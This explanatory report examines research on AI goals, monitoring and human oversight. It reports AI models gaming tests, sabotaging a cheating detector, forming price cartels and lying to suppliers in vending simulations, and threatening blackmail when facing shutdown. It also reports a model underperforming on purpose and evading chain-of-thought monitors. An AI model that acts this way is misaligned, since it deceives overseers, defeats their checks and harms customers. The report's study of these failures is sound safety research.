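### What the coalition count leaves out

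The committee example depends heavily on the AI systems voting alike. If the three AI members judged each case independently, there would still be 10 minimal coalitions, and only one of them would contain no people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) covers AI agents that fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude. Copies of one model would probably vote together more often than models from rival companies would, but how often they agree has to be measured.

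People can also revoke decision rights. A parliament that gave an AI system three seats on a planning committee could take them back the next year. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore call disempowerment permanent only when people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. Counting the committee's coalitions accounts for the current distribution of votes, but not for parliament's power to change it.

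These models also omit how much the decisions matter. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. By this definition, holding every seat on a council that has no money gives people little power.

People may still control a seat held by an AI. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses social choice theory to design collective human control of AI, and treats a deployed system as a rule for turning many people's preferences into a decision. An AI member that faithfully followed the residents' votes would resemble an elected delegate, but a researcher who classified members only as people or machines would still record its seat as a loss of human control.

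In an earlier RAND paper, *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, Coleman (1968) cautioned that analysing the power that rules confer can help predict behaviour but is not enough on its own. For example, three people with a majority on a committee may approve whatever the AI members suggest. It is also much harder to say who holds a "seat" in a ministry than on a committee, because a ministry's decisions pass through dozens of drafts and meetings. Moon and Boudreaux say that their metrics suit a wide variety of decisions, but researchers have not yet applied them widely to real institutions.

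A coalition count also does not explain why people would give up seats. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) offers a reason. Each user may sensibly save time by not checking an AI system's output, but if most users do this, the standard of knowledge they all rely on declines. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma. As in the layoff trap, each person gains by doing what leaves everyone worse off. Hila argues that shared norms and institutional rules can prevent this by committing users to check. For example, a newspaper could require its reporters to verify every fact supplied by AI, but a reporter working alone has no such rule.

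### Participation thresholds and tests of reversibility

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The leaders of the United States and China agreed to a rule of this kind for nuclear weapons in November 2024, according to RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025). Under the agreement, humans, not AI, should decide whether to use the weapons.

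In the committee example, suppose AI systems hold three of the five seats, but such a threshold requires at least one person's vote for every decision. The two people can then veto anything by both refusing, but they still cannot pass anything without the AI systems. The veto is worth little if they have no time to study what they are voting on. A president with ten minutes to choose among options that software has prepared is in much the same position as Aghion and Tirole's hurried boss.

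Moon and Boudreaux also want researchers to design tests of how AI systems affect human decision-making. They want organisations and governments to track who belongs to decisive coalitions over time. Boudreaux suggests monitoring how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. In June 2026, he said RAND was still developing "agency audits" for this purpose.

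Aghion and Tirole warned that counting how often a boss overrules a subordinate can mislead, because the subordinate may not propose what he expects the boss to reject. An AI system trained on past approvals could produce the same pattern. A low override rate might then mean that the AI had learned what its managers wanted, or that the managers had stopped reading its proposals.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. Boudreaux gives three reasons why this might become impossible: AI systems in control might not give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing systems from so many institutions would be expensive and complex. A water company could test for the last two problems by running its network without the software for a day. It would learn roughly how difficult and expensive reversal would be,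 but a test on a quiet day would tell it little about how staff would manage during a flood.

The company would also need employees who still knew how to run the network. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors, summarised by MIT, very accurate AI agents reduce people's incentive to learn, and shared knowledge then declines. Modestly accurate AI can bring a net benefit, but with very accurate AI the loss of knowledge outweighs the gain. The model also has a tipping point, because shared knowledge lasts only if people keep learning. If the company waited until its experienced operators had retired, it might have nobody left to run the test.

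## Experiments on what AI systems pursue and whether people can tell

When people approve an AI system's proposals without checking them, the results depend on the goal the system has learned, which those people can only infer from the proposals. Researchers can investigate the goal better by planting one in a model and seeing whether other people find it, or by giving an agent a shop to run and reading its emails to suppliers.

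### Why training does not settle the goal

Suppose a company trains an agent to pay invoices. The trainers show it thousands of past invoices, let it pay or refuse each one, and reward it when it does what an experienced accountant did. Eventually the agent agrees with the accountant every time, but it could have learned any of these goals:

| Learned goal | Ordinary invoices, as in training | Genuine invoice with no order number | Fake invoice copied from a real order |
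|---|---|---|---|
| Pay what the company owes | Agrees with the accountant | Pays | Refuses |
| Pay whatever matches an order | Agrees with the accountant | Refuses | Pays |
| Do what a reviewer would approve | Agrees with the accountant | Does what the reviewer expects | Pays if the reviewer would miss the fraud |

The agent's training results cannot distinguish these goals, because the past invoices included neither of the unusual kinds. If there are ten kinds of invoice and the examples cover seven, the agent could pay or refuse each of the other three. Eight policies (2 × 2 × 2) would then earn a perfect score in training, but only one of them would handle all ten kinds correctly. With 20 kinds missing, more than a million policies would earn a perfect score. Among these, training tends to produce policies that are easy to learn from the examples, and matching order numbers is probably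 easier than working out what the company owes.

This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The trainers rewarded the right behaviour, but the system learned a goal that produces the wrong behaviour in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) demonstrated it with a video game. During training, the coin that the agent had to reach was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

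In *reward hacking*, the reward is flawed, so a system scores well without doing the job. For example, a coding agent might edit the tests that check its program instead of fixing the program. This is an example of Goodhart's law in training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research organisation METR, concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their test's scoring program worked, not by stealing the answers.

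### A model that learned to cheat

Cheating on programming tests would be a fairly minor problem if it were confined to those tests. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported an experiment in which it spread further. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic paper that re-examined the model, MacDiarmid's team first trained it on invented documents describing particular ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then rewarded it for passing the tests in coding tasks that Anthropic really uses for training.

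The model learned to cheat on a large fraction of the tasks. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as writing subtly sabotaged code. When the researchers asked it for a program to detect cheating, it tried to weaken the program 12% of the time. After ordinary safety training based on people's ratings of its answers, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved as a coding agent, so anyone who tested it only by chatting would have thought the training had worked.

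The invented documents made cheating much more likely, so the experiment does not show how often normal training produces such a model. The researchers also found that if they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it went on cheating but mostly did not develop the wider misbehaviour. That misbehaviour apparently came less from the cheating than from what the model learned to associate with it.

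### An audit for a planted goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), another Anthropic team, Marks and colleagues, tested whether people could discover a model's hidden goal. They trained a model to believe that reward models, the programs that imitate human ratings, have fixed biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and some answers higher if they recommend bottled water. The model learned to cater to these biases while concealing that it was doing so.

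Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data. Most companies that buy AI services can likewise only converse with the models they use. They also have less reason to look for hidden objectives than the four teams, who knew they were taking part in an audit.

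### Whether models have consistent preferences

Researchers can also ask a model what it prefers without planting anything. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They repeated the questions with the order of the outcomes reversed.

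If the answers were random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. The researchers then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it, with some random variation around an average. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ((average of x − average of y) / √(variance of x + variance of y)),

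where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model chooses *x* about 76% of the time. This formula predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and rated its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were less willing to accept future changes to their preferences, though most were strongly averse to gaining power by force. Their preferences were also more alike than those of smaller models, which is a bad sign for using several models to catch one another's mistakes.

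But the choice of questions can greatly affect such results. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' answers to survey questions about cultural values varied widely with the format. In *Utility Engineering*, the models could answer only "A" or "B", so they could not say that two lives were worth the same.

The exchange rates are also less precise than they look. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving *N* lives in a country is *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, a rate of ten to one means that changing the country shifts the model's answers as much as multiplying the number of lives by ten. A model that hardly responds to the number of lives could therefore produce this rate with only a slight preference between countries.

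It is also unclear how much such preferences affect what a model does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of options where it had a clear preference, wrote the start of its answer so that it chose the other option, and let it continue. In 88% of cases it argued for the option they had written in, so its stated preferences did very little to steer its behaviour.

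### Giving an agent a shop

Running a business gives an AI agent an objective and many ways to reach it. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop with real customers. Claude could research suppliers, set prices, manage stock and deal with requests. The shop lost money in the first phase because Claude's mistakes accumulated and customers exploited its discounts, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). The second phase went better, but Anthropic had introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and new roles at the same time, so it is unclear which of these changes helped.

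Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a test with Wall Street Journal journalists that ended worse. One agent had $1,000 to run a kiosk, and a second acted as its chief executive. The first agent ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

One possible explanation is that training rewards a chatbot for pleasing whoever is talking to it, which loses money when the chatbot runs a shop. If so, the written objective was profit, but the learned goal was something closer to approval. However, an agent that was bad at business would also have lost money, and these models were much weaker than today's.

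Agents have behaved in the opposite way in Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulated version. An agent starts with 500 dollars and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year while dealing with dishonest suppliers and other disruptions, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. It is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, and is scored only on the final balance. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over 8,000 dollars on average. In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record of 11,182 dollars, averaged over five runs, TechFeed reported. That is less than a fifth of the roughly 63,000 dollars that the designers estimate a good strategy would earn.

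In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, then congratulated itself on its "pricing coordination". It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it, according to Futurism. Opus 5 invented rival bids to use against suppliers, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour of its recent models. Both findings could be right, since a model can behave honestly in its developer's tests and differently when it has competitors to beat.

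If dishonest agents earned more, companies under competitive pressure would have a reason to prefer them. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) seems to support this concern. Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors, and Andon Labs found none of their deception in it, though it still joined price cartels, less often than they had. The next month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the deception had returned. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

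Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had earlier beaten Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding every customer who asked, whereas Opus 4.7 had invented quotes and refunded nobody. GPT-5.5 did take part in price cartels, so its success does not prove that honesty is profitable. The models also differ in skill, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of dishonesty. To measure that effect, researchers would have to run the same model with and without a rule against lying.

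The instructions also encouraged some of this conduct. A careful company would tell its agent to obey the law and pay refunds, but it would still need to anticipate each prohibition or rely on the agent to infer any the company left out.

### Reading what a model does not write

An owner can read an agent's emails, but much of the agent's processing never appears in words. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a way to read part of that processing, which they call the *Jacobian lens*.

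As a model processes text, it passes a long list of numbers through a series of layers, each of which updates the list. Call the list at some middle layer *h*. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in *h* alters the list at the final layer, both at that point in the text and later on. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, *J*. The model already has a table, *W*, that turns the final list into a score for every word it could say next. So the product

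W × J × h

gives, after some rescaling, a score for each word that the activity at the middle layer would tend to make the model say sooner or later.

The words with the highest scores often don't appear in the text. When the researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" before the model answered 8. When they replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6, so the model was using that pattern to reach its answer.

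Gurnee and colleagues then applied the lens to the model with the hidden objective. Even on innocuous questions, such as one asking for the product of 17 and 23, "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-scoring words. In a comparison model without the planted objective, neither word appeared on any prompt. An older method of reading the layers found neither word in either model.

They also gave 40 ordinary coding requests to versions of the model that had learned to cheat. When one of these versions began answering a request for a program that checks credit card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Safety training weakened this signal but did not remove it.

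These results are impressive, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among words such as "chat" and "assistant", and an inspector who didn't know what the model was hiding would be unlikely to find that mix alarming. In the cheating model, the suspicious words appeared once it had read the invented documents, before it had earned any reward for cheating, so they may have reflected what it had read rather than a plan. On requests unrelated to code, the lens showed no sign of trouble in any version.

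The lens also casts doubt on tests of good behaviour. In an older test, an AI email assistant learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorts to blackmail in this scenario, but Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed the patterns corresponding to those words and reran the test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Some of its good conduct had apparently depended on recognising the scenario as a test. An agent working in a real company would have less reason to behave as if it were being tested.

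Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. It picks up only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and the patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Without these patterns, the model still writes fluently and recalls facts but can hardly reason through several steps. The lens therefore seems best suited to finding deliberate plans and may miss a bad habit that needs no deliberation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently reproduced some of the findings on another model. Using the lens requires access to the model's internal numbers, which the makers of most leading commercial models do not share with customers.

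### Written reasoning that has become harder to monitor

Most monitoring is simpler and relies on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act, known as a *chain of thought*. Developers can search it for signs of misconduct. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this a valuable but "fragile" check, Gizmodo reported.

In March 2026, monitoring AI models' reasoning still looked reliable. OpenAI tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks with simple instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the models mostly failed, which suggested that they could not easily hide anything in their reasoning.

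By September, OpenAI had a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model's technical documentation calls the decline in monitorability "substantial".

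These findings come largely from tests in which people instructed Astra to hide. OpenAI found no evidence of encoded reasoning hidden in innocent text, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This would suggest that Astra behaves better if the monitors are equally good at spotting misbehaviour in both models. But if they rely partly on incriminating reasoning, a model that writes less of it could receive fewer flags without behaving any better.

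Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal activity through some of the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because competitors might take the technique further, until people could not read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, warned that others might do so even if OpenAI did not. If the design makes models cheaper or more capable, a company that gave it up to keep its models' reasoning readable would face the same competitive pressure as a firm that declined to automate.

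### Repairing the failures that people can measure

People might not need to read a model's goal if they could reliably correct its behaviour. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller models, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and agreeing with users who are wrong.

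For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, devised training methods and tried each method on the faulty model for about 30 minutes. A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raised a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 90% achieved three-quarters of the possible improvement. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests so that a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the result on even one test.

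The agents reduced all ten failures. Their methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reported that on deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

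Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. People could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited somewhat from luck. The repairs also made all ten models less accurate at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points, although the drops were too small for the study's checks to reject the methods.

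In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, its best method had brought that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. So a less capable system can help correct a more capable one, at least for faults that an automated audit can detect.

The results weaken the claim that people cannot change what AI systems pursue. A developer that can measure a fault can probably reduce it quickly and cheaply. But the study needed a way to measure every failure, and Christiano's original worry was about goals that people cannot measure. Chen and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to problems without a good test, and that the faults in a new model may be too rare or too unfamiliar for anyone to have written a test for them.

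The agents also cheated occasionally. The monitoring system flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, mostly for resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Agents sometimes tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result. But the reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots, and the true number of cases could be higher.

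The study also gives AI companies a reason to hand the work of correcting AI to AI agents. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. A company that trusts this result would save money by leaving people out of the search for corrections. It would then depend on its monitors to detect when the search went wrong, and it would have fewer people who understood how the corrections worked.

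### From one model to a society

Experiments in which researchers plant a goal in a model show that people who can only talk to the model may miss what it is pursuing, and that misconduct can survive safety training that appears to have worked. Nobody knows how many deployed systems have such faults, partly because researchers choose which faults to build into their test models, so the experiments can show that a fault is possible but not how common it is.

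Societies also have defences that a simulation lacks. When the vending agents fixed the price of water, their simulated customers could not complain to a competition authority or a newspaper. A real cartel has to survive investigators, whistleblowers and new competitors. However, most experiments examine one model at a time, and groups may behave worse. Anthropic's *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone.

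The cartel also shows a problem that better inspection of AI systems would not solve. Each agent roughly followed its instructions and made money for its owner, while the customers paid more. This is a small example of a bad collective direction. An owner who could read all of an agent's processing might find nothing that conflicted with their own wishes, and the remedy would be a law against price fixing. The simulation cannot show whether a human owner who read the agents' emails would have stopped the cartel or welcomed the profit.

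## Experiments on people who delegate to AI or supervise it

An owner who reads her agents' emails can stop a price cartel only if she is still paying attention and knows what a fair price would be. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation undermines both conditions. She described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice and lose track of the details as a machine does more of the job, but still have to take over when something rare and difficult happens. She added that even a motivated person cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing changes.

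Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They claim that supervising an agent weakens the abilities a supervisor needs.

### How supervising could weaken the supervisor

A programmer who uses a coding agent has to judge whether each of its steps is safe while also finishing her own work. The agent repeatedly prompts her for permission to edit a file or run a program. After dozens of harmless requests, she starts approving them without reading them, which is known as *approval fatigue*. The agent also produces plans and results faster than she can study them, so she takes shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

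They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval, and a tired supervisor approves different things from an alert one. This would matter if, for example, an agent could present either a sound plan that is long and mentions a doubt or a flawed plan that is short and confident.

| | Approves the sound plan | Approves the flawed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Alert supervisor | 90% | 20% |
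| Tired supervisor | 60% | 95% |

If supervisors are tired half the time, they approve the sound plan 75% of the time and the flawed one 57.5% of the time, so training favours the sound plan. If they are tired two-thirds of the time, they approve each plan 70% of the time. If they are tired more often than that, training favours the flawed plan. Supervisors then see more short, confident plans, which give them less reason to stay alert. A developer could interrupt this feedback loop by having fresh reviewers re-examine a sample of approvals and training the agent on their verdicts.

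Mitchell and colleagues did not run an experiment. Their evidence includes developers' descriptions of their own boredom and a study that found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with AI. That finding suggests that people do less mental work when they use AI, but it does not show that they lose the ability to do the work themselves. To test the argument, researchers need to find out whether people accept wrong answers that they could have rejected, and whether they lose the ability to recognize wrong answers.

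### Accepting a wrong answer

The psychologists Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 people took an adapted test of questions that often prompt a wrong first answer. In one question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers varied whether its advice was right. Good advice improved their accuracy, while bad advice made them less accurate than people who had no assistant, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting the machine's answer with little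 scrutiny and letting it override one's own judgment.

In their first experiment, correct advice raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 15. At those rates, an assistant improves people's results on average if it is right more than three times in eight. Accepting most of its answers could therefore be sensible for someone who just wants good results, but not for a supervisor, whose job is to catch the wrong ones. However, the participants were solving short puzzles with little at stake, and nobody had trained them to look for errors.

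AI advice makes people less willing to say that they do not know, even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial reason to be accurate, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026).

Professional training does not seem to remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who used AI to make diagnoses. People reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, wrong AI advice misled doctors even though they had been trained in how AI works and fails. Sánchez treats this evidence as provisional because it comes from single studies or designs with important weaknesses.

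### When human judgment lowers accuracy

A supervisor can also make results worse by rejecting good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviewed, doctors diagnosed written cases. OpenAI's GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors who could use it scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference small enough to be chance.

The doctors would have done much better if they had adopted the answers GPT-4 gave on its own. But it is unclear how often they overruled good advice, because they may have asked GPT-4 less useful questions than the researchers did. The written cases also gave GPT-4 facts that a doctor would normally have to draw out of a patient, so its score does not show that it could replace the doctor in a clinic.

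The evidence from breast screening is much stronger. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two specialists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. With AI, the specialists did 44% less reading and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. The number that surfaced between screening rounds did not rise, so the lighter workload did not lead them to miss more cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

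In another trial, an AI system checked 900 people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist reviewing its results. It detected 87% of those who had the damage and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not. If specialists had to approve every result, they would have less time for patients who need treatment. There is a good case for delegating narrow tasks like these, where doctors can establish the right answer later. But a hospital that delegates them will employ fewer people who read such images every day.

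### Learning a skill with AI help

The clearest randomised evidence about skills comes from people who are still learning. In 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a trial for Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but this difference could have been due to chance.

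Within the assisted group, engineers who asked the AI to explain things tended to score higher than those who let it write the code. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so the more able ones may simply have asked better questions. The trial covered a single session, with the test straight afterwards. It shows that AI help can stop people from learning a skill, but not that it makes them lose a skill they already have.

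*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of the field, finds that in randomised trials AI reliably improves people's performance while they are using it. Experiments that also measured what people learned have had at most about 1,000 participants. Usage records cover millions of interactions but do not show what people learned.

Other studies had similar results to the coding trial, but their evidence about the cause is weaker. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. Those who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, but people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask.

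*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. It identified a pattern in practice records that was associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for people linked to the leading international student contests. A plausible explanation is that those contests test people without AI, so the people who qualify are those who used AI to practise more effectively, while those who let it practise for them fail to get in. The study was observational, so it cannot rule out other differences between the groups.

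### Experienced doctors before and after AI

Colonoscopy provides the best-known evidence of deskilling among experts. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The doctors still did some examinations without AI, and their detection rate in these was 22.4%, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

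This was a before-and-after comparison, so another change in the same months could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 examinations in the three months before they began using AI and 1,382 in the three months after. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for how hurried the doctors were.

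The examinations with AI also give a reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients. That was fewer than the same doctors had found without AI a few months earlier, even though AI raises detection by about eight percentage points on average in randomised trials. The drop could be chance. The patients or working conditions may also have changed, or the doctors may have been looking less carefully even with the AI on. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit, because using AI on other days had already worsened the doctors' performance without it.

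A Norwegian trial that shares an author, Yuichi Mori, with the Polish study reached a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

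| Detection rate | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while using it on other days | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group was significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The less experienced doctors' higher rate at the end may reflect different patients, since the difference almost disappears after adjustment. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with any final rate between about 23%, which would be a fall, and about 31%, which would be a rise.

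The trial also tested the Norwegian doctors after they had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had probably become less attentive rather than less skilled, which is easier to believe of people with decades of experience who had used AI for three months. But inattention would still make them poor supervisors for as long as the AI was in use.

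A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on the study, calls the result reassuring, but doctors may have improved over the three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI performed better later, but they studied only six doctors. None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to months of work with or without AI, which would be the best way to settle the disagreement.

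### Letting a machine cheat or cooperate

Delegation can also make people more willing to act dishonestly. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants and published the results in 2025. In their main task, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. When they reported it themselves, about 95% were honest. When they wrote explicit rules for a machine to report for them, about 75% were. When they only had to set the machine's goal, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, no more than 16% chose full honesty.

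Vaguer instructions made it easier for people to cheat without asking for it. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) note in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that people preferred the dishonesty to be implicit in the machine's design. Köbis and colleagues also found that language models obeyed explicit requests to cheat more often than human agents did. The stakes were small, and nobody risked a fine or their reputation. Still, a shop owner who tells an AI agent to maximise profit is in a similar position, since she can benefit from a cartel she never asked for.

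In other experiments, delegation made people behave better. In a *collective-risk game*, players must together pay enough into a shared fund to prevent a loss. In a common version, six players get 40 dollars each and have ten rounds to collect 120 dollars. If they fail, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses whatever they kept. If all six pay half their money, they reach the target and each keeps 20 dollars. A player who pays nothing keeps 40 dollars if the others make up the difference, but only 4 dollars on average if the group fails.

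According to Han and colleagues, groups reached the target significantly more often when each player chose a ready-made agent or programmed one to play for them. People also made fairer offers in bargaining games when they acted through a programmed agent. The likely reason is that an agent keeps to its strategy, while a person who sees others contribute little in the first round may stop paying out of anger.

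The benefit remained when players could revise their agent's strategy. They still aimed for the target and reacted less to a bad first round than people playing for themselves. They also knew what strategy they had chosen, unlike a manager who relies on an AI system whose learned goal is unknown. However, some players ended up with much more money than others, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves.

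People may also cooperate less when they deal with someone else's agent. Han and colleagues cite experiments in which people cooperated less with machines than with other people, and were keen to exploit machines they expected to be cooperative.

### Friction, rotation and practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues propose making supervision less smooth. A supervisor might have to record her own decision before seeing the AI's, or say what evidence would change her mind. Staff would take breaks, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the work without AI. Employers would also plant known errors in the AI's output.

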